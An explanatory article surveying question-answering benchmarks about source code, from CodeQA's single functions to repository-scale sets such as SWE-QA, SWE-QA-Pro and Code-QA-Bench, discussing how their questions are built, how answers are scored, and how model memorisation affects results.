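# Question Answering About Whole Codebases: From CodeQA to Repository-Scale Benchmarks

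## From questions about one function to questions about a whole repository

Codebase question answering is the task of writing answers to ordinary-language questions about an existing program, without changing the program. A developer who has just joined a project might want to know where the program checks passwords, or why it stores dates as plain numbers. Developers usually find out by reading the code for an hour or interrupting a colleague. A language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude) can read the code instead. To measure how well models answer these questions, researchers build benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a method for scoring the answers.

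*CodeQA* (Liu and Wan, 2021) defined the task as answering, in free text, a question about a piece of source code *c*, the text of a program as programmers write it. The answer may be a word, a phrase or a sentence, and it usually cannot be copied straight from the code. The definition does not specify the size of *c*, which has changed more than any other part of the task since 2021. In CodeQA, *c* is a single function, a named block of instructions that does one job and that other parts of the program run ("call") by name. In newer benchmarks, *c* is a repository, meaning all the files of one software project and their recorded history. The 50 repositories behind *RepoProbe* (2026), a benchmark of 500 questions, average about 1,200 files and 380,000 lines of code.

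Programmers change a live repository all the time, so a benchmark's makers fix a commit, one saved state of the repository, to keep the correct answers correct. The model also needs a way to access the code. With direct prompting, it gets the question but no access to the repository, so it can only draw on its training. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches the repository for pieces that seem relevant and adds them to the prompt, the text that the model receives. An agent is a language model that works in steps, using tools to search and read the files and sometimes to run the code, and chooses each step based on what it has found so far. The software that supplies those tools and runs the steps is called the harness; Claude Code and Codex are two examples.

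To grade answers, the benchmark's makers settle on a reference answer that they treat as correct, but a good free-text answer rarely matches it word for word. Recent benchmarks therefore often use an LLM judge, a large language model that grades another model's answer.

CodeQA predates most of the work described here. Its functions are short enough for a model to read in full, so the model didn't have to search for relevant code. Automatic scoring compared the words in the model's short answer with those in a short reference answer.

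### Comments turned into questions

Earlier in 2021, before Chenxiao Liu and Xiaojun Wan of Peking University published CodeQA, Bansal, Eberhart and colleagues assembled 10.9 million question-and-answer examples about single subroutines (functions) in *A Neural Question Answering System for Basic Questions about Subroutines*. By Liu and Wan's account, only a third of those questions were free-form. Others were of the kind "What are the parameters to the method?", which a simple program can answer by splitting the code into its grammatical parts. Liu and Wan wanted questions that take some understanding. They also wanted short answers to specific questions, because these are easier to grade than the output of code summarisation, an established task in which models describe whole functions and can do so in many ways.

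Liu and Wan made their questions and answers from comments, the notes that programmers leave in code for human readers and that don't affect what the program does. They used two existing collections of code from GitHub, a website where programmers keep repositories, with about 100,000 Python functions and over 70,000 Java functions, each with its comment. They assumed that each comment describes its function accurately. If it does, a question made from the comment comes with a correct answer, and nobody has to write either by hand.

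The conversion was automatic. Rules first discarded comments containing words such as "TODO" or "license" and added a subject to comments that lacked one, so "attach votes count" became "the code attaches votes count". One program then parsed each sentence, and another labelled the parts that express time, place, manner, cause or purpose. Templates replaced one part of the sentence with a question word and used that part as the answer. For example, "The code takes a screenshot after every test" became the question "When does the code take a screenshot?", with the answer "After every test." Verbs also yielded yes/no questions, and the answer was "no" if the comment contained "not".

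These steps produced 203,229 candidate pairs for Java and 115,807 for Python. Liu and Wan then dropped pairs whose answer was only a pronoun or words like "this method". They also deleted most of the questions with the answer "yes", which had heavily outnumbered those with "no". This left 119,778 question-answer pairs for Java and 70,085 for Python, about 60% of the candidates. The dataset leaves out the comments, so a model has to produce a phrase from the missing comment given only the function and the question.

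The answers are short, averaging 4.74 tokens in Java and 4.07 in Python (a token is roughly a word or a symbol), while the functions average about 120 tokens in Java and 49 in Python. About 67% of the questions begin with "what", 9% with "how" and 1% with "why", though another 5% begin with "for what purpose". Liu and Wan also sorted 100 of the Python question-answer pairs by hand: 63 concerned what the code does, 17 a property such as a condition that must hold, 11 how it works, and 9 its purpose. The mix is skewed this way because the templates can only produce questions about what a comment states, and most comments state what a function does.

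A "why" question made this way can also be unfair to the model. One comment in the paper explains that the code always returns true "since we wanna get all vars in scope". The template turns this comment into a question, but the answer is the programmer's intention, which a model may be unable to infer from the code once the comment is removed.

### What the scores meant

Liu and Wan trained four kinds of neural network on 80% of the pairs and tested them on 10%. The Seq2seq model reads the question and code as one sequence and writes the answer word by word, while the dual encoder reads the question and code separately. The third model is a Transformer, the design that underlies today's language models. The fourth, CodeBERT, is a Transformer whose input-reading half had already been trained on a large body of code and text. In the table, exact match is the percentage of answers identical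 to the reference, and F1 measures the word overlap between the two, from 0 to 100. The last two rows cover a sample of 100 questions per language, which an experienced programmer also answered.

| Test set | Java, exact match | Java, F1 | Python, exact match | Python, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2seq | 3.23 | 19.75 | 2.84 | 23.27 |
| Dual encoder | 4.06 | 21.16 | 2.22 | 18.97 |
| Transformer | 4.41 | 22.04 | 3.35 | 24.59 |
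| CodeBERT | 6.20 | 29.20 | 4.93 | 31.56 |
| CodeBERT, 100 questions | 9.00 | 32.07 | 8.00 | 34.10 |
| Programmer, same 100 | 34.00 | 64.06 | 32.00 | 61.59 |

The bottom row deserves more attention than the paper gives it. A professional programmer who could see the function gave the reference answer only a third of the time. Much of that shortfall probably comes from differences in wording. For a Java function that sorts columns, the reference is "in asc order". CodeBERT's correct answer, "in ascending order", gets the same F1 as the Transformer's opposite answer, "in desc order", because each shares two of its three words with the reference.

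The gap between CodeBERT and the programmer is better evidence, since both were scored against the same reference answers. On a scale of 1 to 3, human graders gave CodeBERT's test answers 1.89 for correctness in Java and 1.79 in Python, while its grammar and fluency got 2.40 and 2.50. So the models of 2021 wrote passable phrases that were often wrong.

Three years later, in *Leveraging Large Language Models in Code Question Answering*, Andryushchenko, Ivanov and colleagues (2024) trained StarCoder, a much larger model with 15.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on a cleaned-up mixture of data. CodeQA's Python half supplied almost nine in ten examples. Exact match was 9.89%, rising to 10.83% after they corrected the grammar of the questions. The test set differs from Liu and Wan's, so the comparison with CodeBERT is rough, but one might have expected more from such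 a large increase in model size.

The data is part of the explanation. Andryushchenko and colleagues selected 100 high-quality test examples and read the model's answers to them. Even among these, they found questions too vague to have one answer, reference answers that did not fit their questions, and functions that lacked the necessary information. In one example, a function named `policy_key` joins a location's category and name with a slash. The question is "What does the code get?" and the reference answer is "the key for a location in a policy file", but nothing in the function refers to a file. They concluded that in most cases the code of one function was not enough to fully answer many of the questions someone might reasonably ask, and they named repository-level question answering as the way forward.

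### Reading the answer off the names

A function can also contain too much help. Liu and Wan introduce their task with this piece of Java:

```
public void insertChildAt(Element child, int index) {
    setChildParent(child);
    children.add(index, child);
}
```

The first line gives the function's name and its two parameters, an item named `child` and a whole number named `index`. The second line passes `child` to another function, `setChildParent`. The third inserts `child` into a list named `children` at position `index`. The question is "What does the code insert at the specified index?" and the reference answer is "The given child."

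Someone who has never programmed can answer this question. The function's name contains the words "insert", "child" and "at", and the question mentions one of the two parameters, so the other is the answer. The reader doesn't need either line of the function's body. If the programmer had chosen neutral names, so that a function `f` took `a` and `b`, passed `a` to `g`, and then ran `c.add(b, a)`, the behaviour would be the same, but the reader would have to know that `add`, on a Java list, takes the position first and the item second.

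Two later studies ran this kind of experiment at scale. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) replaced the names in Python classes (bundles of related functions and data) with placeholders and asked models to summarise the code. With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as the judge, GPT-4o's own score fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100 and DeepSeek V3's fell from 87.7 to 76.7. GPT-4o recognised one class as a Minesweeper game when it saw the original names, but described updates to a grid line by line when they were replaced. Its score fell only from 73.4 to 70.1 on solutions to programming-contest problems, where variables tend to have names like `a` and `n` anyway.

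Some of the loss on classes is to be expected, since a human reader would also find it harder to say what code is for without meaningful names. That explanation applies less to a second test by Le and colleagues, in which a model had to predict the code's output. Renaming cannot change the output, yet the share of correct first answers on classes fell from 85.7% to 76.1%.

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, went further and gave functions names from unrelated code. The models' outputs often moved towards what the false names suggested. Special prompts and extra training did not remove the effect. The effect was smaller in a control task where the models could work out the answer from nearby code without the name. Shen and colleagues add that names are usually informative and that people rely on them too.

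Neither study used CodeQA's questions, and the models they tested, including GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, are well behind current ones, so the size of the effect today is uncertain. The worry still applies to CodeQA because the way it was built almost guarantees overlap between the names in the code and the words in the answers. The programmer who chose the names usually also wrote the comment that supplied the answer, and people tend to use the same words for the same things. A model could correctly answer "The given child" either by following the code or by reading only the first line.

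### Questions that people really asked

Liu and Wan first tried to collect real questions from GitHub, Stack Overflow (a site where programmers answer one another's questions) and LeetCode (a site with programming exercises). They gave up on all three because the answers usually relied on knowledge from outside the code. A wrong answer is hard to interpret with such data, because the model may have misinterpreted the function or the function may never have contained the answer. Experienced developers could have written questions without this problem from scratch, but Liu and Wan judged that too slow and expensive.

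Other datasets of the period ran into the same difficulty and dealt with it in different ways.

*CoSQA* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2021) pairs queries from Bing's search logs, such as "python check if argument is list", with Python functions. Human annotators labelled 20,604 pairs according to whether the function answers the query. To keep only queries that a function could answer, the team removed those containing any of more than 100 keywords, including "why". A successor, *CoSQA+* (2024), reuses the queries and pairs each with several candidate functions.

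*CS1QA* (Lee, Seonwoo and Oh, 2022) also used questions from the classroom, taking 9,237 from chats between students and teaching assistants in an introductory Python course and pairing each with the student's code at that moment. The models had to classify the question, pick out the relevant lines, or find a similar earlier question and reuse its answer. Lee and colleagues left the task of writing new answers for later, because doing so from long and often faulty student code seemed too hard at the time.

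*CodeQueries* (Sahu, Mandal and colleagues, 2022) takes its questions from 52 checks in CodeQL, a tool that analyzes code without running it. One check, for example, finds classes that inherit two conflicting definitions of the same thing. The model receives a whole Python file and has to mark the stretches of code that make up the answer. Fifteen of the checks take more than one step of reasoning. Given only a description of the check, GPT-3.5-Turbo marked exactly the right stretches within ten attempts in 20.84% of the examples that had code to mark. A file is a step up from a function, but the questions are about defects and leave out what a newcomer to the project would want explained.

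Two datasets took their questions from Stack Overflow. *ProCQA* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gathered about 5 million question-answer pairs in 11 programming languages, mainly to train and test code search. *InfiBench* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2024) selected 234 questions across 15 languages and had experts define automatic checks for each, such as keywords that a good answer must contain. GPT-4 led the original ranking with 70.64%. Both datasets test general programming knowledge. A question may include a few lines of code, but the model has no project to explore.

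CodeQA did not use questions from GitHub because they depended on outside knowledge. Those questions became useful once a model could have the whole repository, because the information missing from a function is often in another file, and the questions test whether the model can find it. Real questions also differ in type from CodeQA's. *SWE-QA* (Peng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) mined GitHub issues (problem reports and discussions on a project's page) for a repository-level benchmark, and 23.1% of the questions in them were "why" questions and 13.3% were "what" questions, compared with 1% and 67% in CodeQA.

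However, only some outside knowledge is in the repository. *LongCodeBench* (2025), a test of models that accept very long inputs, used a language model to turn GitHub issues into multiple-choice questions. General coding knowledge alone was enough to answer 64% of them.

### What one function leaves out

Another of CodeQA's Java functions, `create`, makes a log file. It stops with an error if the file already exists. Otherwise it opens the file with a buffer (a temporary store for data on its way to the disk) and writes a few identifying numbers. It then registers the new file with something named `logFlushTask`, if that exists. The question is "What does the code create?" and the reference answer is "a new log file".

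A programmer maintaining this code would also want to know when the program starts a new log file and what happens to the old one. That depends on the callers, the places elsewhere in the program that run `create`, which the function does not list. The programmer might also ask how big the buffer is. The function uses a value named `bufferSize` but does not set it. The value may be a constant in another file or come from the project's configuration, the settings that let the same code behave differently on two machines. Even the wording of the error message is missing, because the dataset's Java code has the placeholder `STRING` in place of the text.

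The line about `logFlushTask` raises a question about architecture, or how the parts of a program divide up the work. Presumably some other component writes the logs to disk at intervals. A reader can learn whether that component always exists, and what a crash would lose if it doesn't, only by finding it and reading how it fits together with this code. Such questions are common at the scale of a repository. Peng and colleagues found that 77.6% of the questions in their benchmark need knowledge from more than one file.

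Another question is why the function leaves an existing file unchanged instead of adding to it or replacing it. Perhaps an earlier version overwrote somebody's data, or perhaps the author was just being careful. The code would be the same in both cases. Any surviving explanation is likely to be in a commit message, the project's documentation, or an old GitHub discussion, which may not be among the repository's files.

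## Where the questions come from

Public GitHub discussions are an obvious source of questions about whole repositories. An issue thread contains a real person's question and sometimes a maintainer's answer. Benchmark makers have also written questions themselves or had language models generate them from the code. The choice of source makes a good deal of difference to how many of the questions can be answered from the repository.

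### Taking issue threads as they are

Hu, Peng and colleagues (2024) built *CodeRepoQA* from GitHub issues. They downloaded about 636,000 issues from 30 repositories with over 5,000 stars each (a star is a GitHub user's bookmark) and kept 585,687 of them, or 92%, as entries. The projects use Python, Java, TypeScript, JavaScript and Go, though Python and TypeScript supply 73% of the entries. The average thread has 6.62 turns. The last reply from someone on the project's side serves as the reference answer, and the model receives the messages before it.

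Automatic filters removed bot messages and threads that were very short or very long, were marked as duplicates, contained links outside GitHub, or had only one participant. They did not check whether anyone asked a question about the code.

Hu and colleagues illustrate their data with a thread that shows why that matters. A contributor to SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, requests a change in what several functions return. A project member replies that SciPy might move towards a common standard for such functions. In the next reply, someone objects that the existing functions are easier to read and shouldn't be removed so quickly. The last message begins, "I was not suggesting a removal." By the benchmark's rule, that message is the reference answer. To reproduce it, a model would have to guess what its writer had meant by an earlier remark, and reading SciPy's code wouldn't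 help.

Hu and colleagues scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how similar its text was to the reference answer. The best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, averaged 0.18, and CodeQwen, a small model with 7 billion parameters, scored slightly higher than GPT-4. They concluded that larger models are not always better at this task. If many threads are like the SciPy one, a simpler explanation is that the test didn't separate good answers from bad ones.

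### Keeping one issue in a thousand

Chen, Zhao and colleagues built *CoReQA* (January 2025) from 1.6 million closed issues in 218 popular Python, Java, Go and TypeScript repositories. They dropped bug reports and feature requests, which tend to end in a code change rather than an answer. They also required each issue to include code and at least three comments that other users had marked with a thumbs-up or a similar reaction. That left 8,977 issues. A limit of 300 per repository and a check by a language model cut these to 2,127, and the finished benchmark has 1,563 question-answer pairs from 176 repositories.

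A model rewrote each issue as a question and condensed the comments into a reference answer, and the team checked a sample by hand. One question is how to set up TipTap, a toolkit for building text editors, so that Enter submits a comment and Shift+Enter still starts a new line. The answer is to use the `addKeyboardShortcuts` function. Anyone who has built something with TipTap could answer this without opening its source code. I suspect such questions are common in issue threads, because many people who open them use the library but don't work on it.

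The scores also make it seem likely that many of the answers didn't depend much on the code. Averaged over three models, accuracy was 6.37 out of 10 without the repository and 6.40 with ten retrieved excerpts. Chen and colleagues attribute the small difference to their search method, which matched keywords and may have missed the relevant code. But 44 of the questions concerned repositories small enough to fit whole into Gemini 1.5's prompt, and including the full repository raised their accuracy only from 5.81 to 5.94. Completeness rose more, from 4.86 to 5.45, so the code was of some use. This sample was small, though, and a 2024 model may have handled such long inputs poorly.

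Threads also rely on facts from elsewhere, such as a linked documentation page. Hu and colleagues dropped threads with outside links, and Chen and colleagues dropped issues whose well-liked comments referred readers to another issue. *RepoProbe* draws on answered threads from GitHub's separate Discussions forum and uses a model to summarise linked pages and merge them into the text, which affected 225 of its 500 questions. All of these methods depend on someone having posted a link, so they miss outside knowledge when a maintainer answers from memory or knows how another company's server behaves.

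### Writing questions for the purpose

*On Improving Repository-Level Code QA for Large Language Models* (Strich, Schneider and colleagues, 2024) introduces Spyder-CodeQA, a dataset of 325 question-answer pairs about Spyder, a program for writing and running Python code. Authors who stick to one project can get to know it well, which helps them ask sensible questions and notice wrong answers. But results from one project can't show whether a model is good at reading code or just happens to know Spyder. Peng and colleagues add that the dataset lacks multi-hop questions, which take several linked steps through the code to answer.

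*RubberDuckBench* (Mohammed, Ayad and colleagues, 2026) adapts its questions from real comments on pull requests, which are proposed changes that other developers review line by line. The team read 100 comments for each of three languages. Only 23% of the Java comments, 35% of the C++ comments and 49% of the Python comments involved reasoning about how the code behaves. The others discussed names, formatting, plans or what the program ought to do.

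A language model then rephrased comments as questions and picked those that suited a coding assistant. Its picks were right 78% of the time, compared with 39% for a keyword search, and three authors had to agree on every question included. In one thread, a reviewer asks a colleague, "Why did you switch to std:map:at?" The colleague had changed how a C++ program looks up an entry in a table, because the old notation can also add entries and the table was no longer supposed to change. The reviewer wanted the colleague's reason, but the benchmark's version leaves out the edit and is about how the two notations differ at that point in the code, which a model can answer from a single commit.

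The benchmark has 15 questions, and each scoring guide took about 12 person-hours to write, or 180 in all. With so few questions, the three best models, which scored 68% to 69%, were not significantly ahead of the next nine. Engineers also wrote the questions for *SWE Atlas*, a benchmark in which models are expected to run the program.

### How SWE-QA generates its questions

Peng and colleagues used issues only to learn what kinds of questions developers ask. They then used a language model to write new questions of those kinds about particular pieces of code.

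SWE-QA started with 77,100 GitHub issues from 11 of the 12 popular Python projects in SWE-bench, a widely used test in which models fix reported bugs. (The twelfth, Django, doesn't use GitHub issues.) Dropping issues shorter than 1,000 characters left 41,955. A language model, instructed to ignore bug reports and keep each question to about 20 words, extracted 127,415 questions from these, about three per issue.

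Two annotators sorted 1,000 of the questions, chosen at random, by hand and worked out the categories as they went. They settled on four question words (what, why, where and how) and 12 intentions, such as finding where a feature is or learning the reason for a design. GPT-5 sorted the remaining 126,415. For each intention, the team wrote templates with gaps, such as "How does `<Module>` implement `<Feature>` in case of `<Condition>`?"

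Filling the gaps in a question template requires knowing what the repository contains. Peng and colleagues used tree-sitter, a tool that breaks source code into its grammatical parts, to build a graph of which file contains which class, which functions call one another and what each file imports from the others. They then chose one function or class and extracted a subgraph containing its definition, its file, the functions that call it and the functions it calls. They gave a language model this subgraph and five templates, and prompted it to write one question "as difficult and complex as possible" that a simple search could not answer.

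After drafting and revising the answers, experienced developers discarded pairs that were ambiguous, wrong or impossible to support from the repository. They kept 48 pairs per repository, 12 for each question word. Version 1, from 2025, has 576 pairs covering the 12 SWE-bench projects. Version 2, which appeared at a conference in July 2026, adds Conan, Reflex and Streamlink from SWE-bench-Live, a newer collection of the same kind. It has 720 pairs from 15 repositories.

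The questions about the 12 original projects are also much longer in version 2. The 48 questions about Astropy, an astronomy library, averaged 15.7 tokens in version 1 and average 32.88 words in version 2. A score on the 576 pairs is therefore not comparable with a score on the 720, even for the same project.

In version 2, answering a question requires an average of 8.71 functions in 3.19 files, and 77.6% of questions need more than one file. One example, from the Python web framework Reflex, is how the methods that turn a page component into text help to keep its appearance separate from its stored data. One of these methods, in the component's own file, gets a description of what should appear on the page. A template in another file turns that description into code for the browser, so a model that reads only the component's file misses this step.

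These figures say little about how involved developers' own questions are, since the prompt demanded difficulty.

### Equal shares and natural shares

The table compares the questions extracted from issues with those in SWE-QA. The figures for the intentions add up to slightly less than the totals because 3.4% of the extracted questions don't fit any intention.

| Question word | Intentions and their shares in issues | Total in issues | Total in SWE-QA |
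|---|---|---|---|
| How | System design 16.6%, algorithms 10.7%, use of APIs and frameworks 6.4% | 35.2% | 25% |
| Where | Features 21.8%, data and control flow 3.8%, identifiers 2.3% | 28.4% | 25% |
| Why | Purpose 11.6%, design rationale 9.5%, performance 1.7% | 23.1% | 25% |
| What | Concepts 7.3%, dependencies 2.6%, architecture 2.5% | 13.3% | 25% |

Equal shares make it easier to compare the four types. With the natural mix, a benchmark of 720 questions would have only about 96 "what" questions instead of 180. The cost is that the average score no longer estimates how a model would do on the questions in the issues. If How, Where, Why and What stand for a model's average score on each type, switching to the natural mix changes its overall average by

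0.102 × How + 0.034 × Where − 0.019 × Why − 0.117 × What.

Correcting for the natural mix of questions changes the average score only slightly, and the direction of the change depends on the version. For version 1, Peng and colleagues reported that models did better on "what" and "why" questions than on the other two types. If the gap was 10 points, the natural mix would lower the average by 1.4 points. For version 2, which has different questions and newer models, they reported stronger results on "how" and "why" questions than on "what" and location questions. A 10-point gap there would raise the average by 0.8 points.

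The question mix could still matter when two models have similar scores. If two models are equal except that one scores 10 points higher on "how" questions and the other scores 10 points higher on "what" questions, they tie in SWE-QA, but the natural mix would put the first model 2.2 points ahead.

The natural mix of questions is uncertain. Under the extraction prompt, the model could rewrite an issue into questions and had to return none if the issue had no good ones. It averaged three questions per issue, which suggests that it sometimes wrote questions nobody had asked. A third of the issues also came from two projects, SymPy and Xarray.

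People may ask an AI assistant different things from what they post in public. *Programming by Chat* (Tang, Chen et al., 2026) analysed 74,998 messages that 899 developers had sent to Cursor and GitHub Copilot, two assistants that work inside a code editor. Developers asked how their system behaved instead of reading the code, and reported symptoms and error output instead of diagnosing bugs themselves. Most of the projects were small and new: 67.3% had a single contributor, and the median project had 15 commits over four active days. The study sorted messages by what the developer was trying to do, so its categories don't map onto the four question words, but a benchmark built from such messages would probably look quite different from SWE-QA.

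### Questions that no developer would ask

Generated questions have two advantages. Peng and colleagues' method works on any repository that tree-sitter can parse, including private ones and ones without issue threads, such as Django. The questions are also new, so no public thread answers a question with the same exact wording.

Model-written questions can be flawed because writing a question doesn't require knowing the answer. One example in SWE-QA is about `guess_filename`, a short function in Requests, a Python library for fetching web pages. The question is why its validation logic would "prevent security vulnerabilities when extracting filenames from file-like objects". The function looks up an object's name, checks that it is text without the angle brackets that Python puts around stand-in names such as `<stdin>`, and returns the name without its folder. The programmer's comment on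 it is "Tries to guess the filename of the given object." Removing the folder does avoid revealing a user's folder names, which could count as a security benefit, but a developer reading this function would be unlikely to assume that its checks are there for security.

Some templates contain an assumption that is fixed before the model receives any code. One version 1 template is for questions about why a module fails "to scale efficiently under high-concurrency conditions", meaning when many tasks run at once. If the chosen module scales well under those conditions, the question has no correct answer, and a reviewer has to catch the problem.

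Other questions are hard mainly because of how the model worded them. One asks what a method returns, but identifies it only as the method that enables "the test helper class representing pathlib.Path objects" to work with Python's standard path conversion. A developer looking at the code would use the method's name, `__fspath__`. Leaving it out defeats a simple keyword search, which the prompt was designed to do. The model being tested then has to work out which method the question is about. This is a fair test of search, but the question is not much like one a colleague would ask.

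In an issue thread, the person who made a decision can sometimes give the actual reason for it. The reference answer to a generated "why" question has to come from the code and documentation, so it may be a sensible justification that the programmer never considered.

### Which projects and languages are covered

| Benchmark | Source of questions | Questions | Repositories | Programming languages |
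|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeRepoQA | Issue threads | 585,687 | 30 | 5 |
| CoReQA | Rewritten issues | 1,563 | 176 | 4 |
| Spyder-CodeQA | Made for one project | 325 | 1 | 1 |
| SWE-QA, version 2 | Templates and parsed code | 720 | 15 | 1 |
| RubberDuckBench | Reworked review comments | 15 | 13 | 3 |
| RepoProbe | Rewritten discussions | 500 | 50 | 15 |

Python appears in nearly all of these benchmarks and is the only language in SWE-QA. It was the main language in 22.0% of the projects that Tang and colleagues studied, behind TypeScript at 25.8%. About 40% of the developers' messages in those projects were in languages other than English, mostly Chinese and Japanese, while the examples printed in the benchmark papers are all in English.

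SWE-QA also gives each repository the same weight, with 48 questions each, whatever its size. Requests has 598 functions, or about 12 per question, while SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, has 33,994, or about 708 per question. The SymPy questions can sample only a small part of the project, and another 48 might give a noticeably different score.

Popularity is harder to avoid, because only projects with many users have plenty of issue threads. Hu and colleagues required 5,000 stars, and Chen and colleagues began with the 500 most-starred repositories in each language. Such projects are also covered by years of tutorials, blog posts and Stack Overflow answers. A model trained on this material may be able to answer a question about Django or Requests without opening any files.

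## Checking that a question cannot be answered without the repository

Researchers call it memorisation when a model answers from its training data instead of the repository provided. The clearest evidence of this in popular projects comes from bug fixing. SWE-bench Verified is a human-checked set of 500 tasks from SWE-bench's 12 Python projects. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had experts reveal each bug report piece by piece to a model that couldn't see the code, and look for correct details that the prompt hadn't yet mentioned. Every model showed clear signs of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks, and could recall parts of the actual fix or its tests on more than 18%. OpenAI wrote in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* that it stopped reporting scores on this benchmark because improvements increasingly reflect exposure during training.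 SWE-QA takes most of its questions from the same 12 projects.

Some models have also memorized more public code than others. *E2E-SWE* (2026) has models build 186 programs from specifications and measures how much of each result overlaps with the public original, in 12-token sequences. For Claude Fable 5, the overlap reached 98% on one program and exceeded 50% on 30 programs. The highest overlap for GPT-5.5 was 23%. A benchmark built on public projects may therefore give some models a larger advantage than others.

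A model without the repository might still answer correctly because it remembers a discussion thread that contains the answer, knows the project from its manual, or guesses well from general programming knowledge and the wording of the question. A question that can be answered by guessing is as poor a test of reading code as one that can be answered from memory.

### Dropping questions that models answer unaided

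The simplest check is to ask a model the question without giving it the repository. On SWE-QA, GPT-5.1 scored 61 out of 100 this way and 71 as an agent with access to the repository, a difference of only ten points. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) designed *SWE-QA-Pro* to widen this gap.

One benchmark uses 26 less-studied repositories, chosen to cover all 48 topics found by grouping 1.7 million GitHub issues from 3,468 Python repositories. Claude Code explored each repository and wrote questions and reference answers. Before people checked these, three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) answered every draft question several times without the repository. A judge model scored their answers for correctness, completeness, relevance, clarity and reasoning.

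Some models score higher than others on everything, so Lyu and colleagues converted each model's average score on a question into a z-score:

z = (score on this question − model's mean score) / standard deviation of the model's scores

A question's difficulty is the average of the three models' z-scores with the sign reversed. Suppose GPT-4o scores 1.0 standard deviations above its mean on a question, Claude 0.5 above and Gemini 0.3 above. The average is 0.6, so the difficulty is −0.6 and the question is a candidate for removal. The final benchmark has 260 questions.

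A z-score only measures a question's difficulty relative to the other drafts. If the models remembered the answers to most of the drafts, they could still answer many questions of above-average difficulty from memory. Using less-known repositories makes this less likely, but the 26 repositories include yt-dlp, a widely used video downloader, and seaborn, a plotting library that is also in SWE-bench.

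The table shows total scores out of 50, with 10 points for each of the five qualities.

| Model | Used in the filter? | Direct prompting | Agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 27.69 | 40.67 | 12.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 25.48 | 39.46 | 13.98 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 26.58 | 33.08 | 6.50 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 28.74 | 38.47 | 9.73 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | No | 27.55 | 38.69 | 11.14 |
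| Devstral Small 2 | No | 25.44 | 37.30 | 11.86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 24.32 | 23.73 | −0.59 |

Claude's correctness score was only 3.34 out of 10 when it could not search the repository's files, and rose to 7.34 when it could. Its total score without search was 27.69, which looks high for a test that is supposed to require the repository, but 16.77 of those points were for relevance and clarity, and such points can be given for a fluent wrong answer.

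Part of the gain is there by construction. Lyu and colleagues kept questions that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had answered badly and then tested the same three models. This probably isn't the main explanation, because GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Devstral had no part in the filter and gained 10.9 points on average, compared with 11.2 for the three that did. (Models trained on similar data may remember similar things, so these three aren't fully independent of the filter either.)

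The scoring is a bigger concern because Lyu and colleagues require answers to cite file paths and line numbers, which a model can hardly know without the repository. An answer given without the repository may therefore lose points even if its explanation is right.

The filter also keeps any question that models answer badly, including those that are too vague to answer or have wrong reference answers, so without human review it would raise the share of flawed questions. Human annotators explored the code, wrote their own answers and revised unclear questions. Agent scores near 40 suggest that most of the remaining questions are answerable.

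A small gap between scores with and without the repository can also mean that a model used the tools poorly, as Llama did. Llama scored about as badly as the others without the repository, so memory does not explain its small gap.

### Taking the documentation away

*Code-QA-Bench* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) instead kept ten famous projects from SWE-bench, including Django and pytest, and measured how much models already knew about them. It tests each question under three conditions. In the closed-book condition, the model is prompted directly, without access to the repository. In the code-only condition, an agent can search a copy of the repository without its documentation, and in the documented condition it can search the full repository.

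A program makes the code-only copy by deleting the manuals, comments and docstrings (descriptions that Python programmers put at the top of a function or class). It keeps the names, so a reader can still tell the purpose of a function called `calculate_distance`.

Zhang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write each answer before its question, whereas most generated benchmarks start with the question. Claude received a passage of documentation as a topic, explored the code, and wrote an answer with at least three facts from specific files and functions. One automatic check compared the answer with the documentation. Another compared each claim with the stripped code and removed anything that only the documentation could support. Claude then wrote a question to fit the answer, along with a rubric listing the points that a good answer should cover.

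This produced 528 questions that should be answerable from the code alone. For another 100 questions, a model wrote the reference answers using only the documentation, not the code. The table gives average scores for four models on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Questions | Closed-book | Code-only | Documented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 528 answerable from code | 0.500 | 0.857 | 0.864 |
| 100 dependent on documentation | 0.629 | 0.860 | 0.931 |

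Access to the code helped much more than access to the documentation. The benefit of code was 0.36 on the 528 main questions. The 0.23 reported in the abstract is for the 100 documentation-dependent questions.

The automatic check had removed questions that needed documentation from the main set, so the tiny difference between code-only and documented scores on that set is weak evidence about models. Zhang and colleagues concede that this result is partly self-confirming. On the other questions, adding documentation raised the score from 0.860 to 0.931, which is better evidence that models use documentation when they need it.

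A third of the score is for specificity, meaning references to particular files and functions, and a model can name files without having opened them. A closed-book score of 0.500 therefore doesn't mean the models remembered half of the answers. Leaving specificity out lowers the closed-book average on the documentation-dependent questions from 0.63 to 0.57.

The wording of a question can also reveal part of the answer. One question asks why Django's `ogrinspect` is "split into a public function and a private _ogrinspect generator" (a generator is a function that produces its results one at a time). The first point in the rubric is that `_ogrinspect` is a generator that produces lines one at a time. A model that knows Python but has never seen Django could get part of this point by explaining the word "generator".

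Agents scored 0.860 on documentation-dependent questions after the documentation was deleted from the repository, but some of that score may come from manuals the models read in training. Only the closed-book condition can reveal this. Closed-book scores were higher on these questions than on the main set, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that models remember documentation better than implementation details. But manuals also deal with general ideas, which are easier to guess. Guessing may also explain why "why" questions had the highest closed-book score of the four types (0.536, against 0.479 to 0.500), perhaps because a plausible reason is easier to invent than a location.

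A model's gain over its closed-book score depends on where it started, so it does not isolate the ability to read code. On the main questions, access to the code raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.560 to 0.891 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 0.442 to 0.892. The two finished about level, so DeepSeek's larger gain reflects only its lower closed-book score. Claude's higher closed-book score might not all come from memory either, because Claude wrote the reference answers and may describe things in a similar way.

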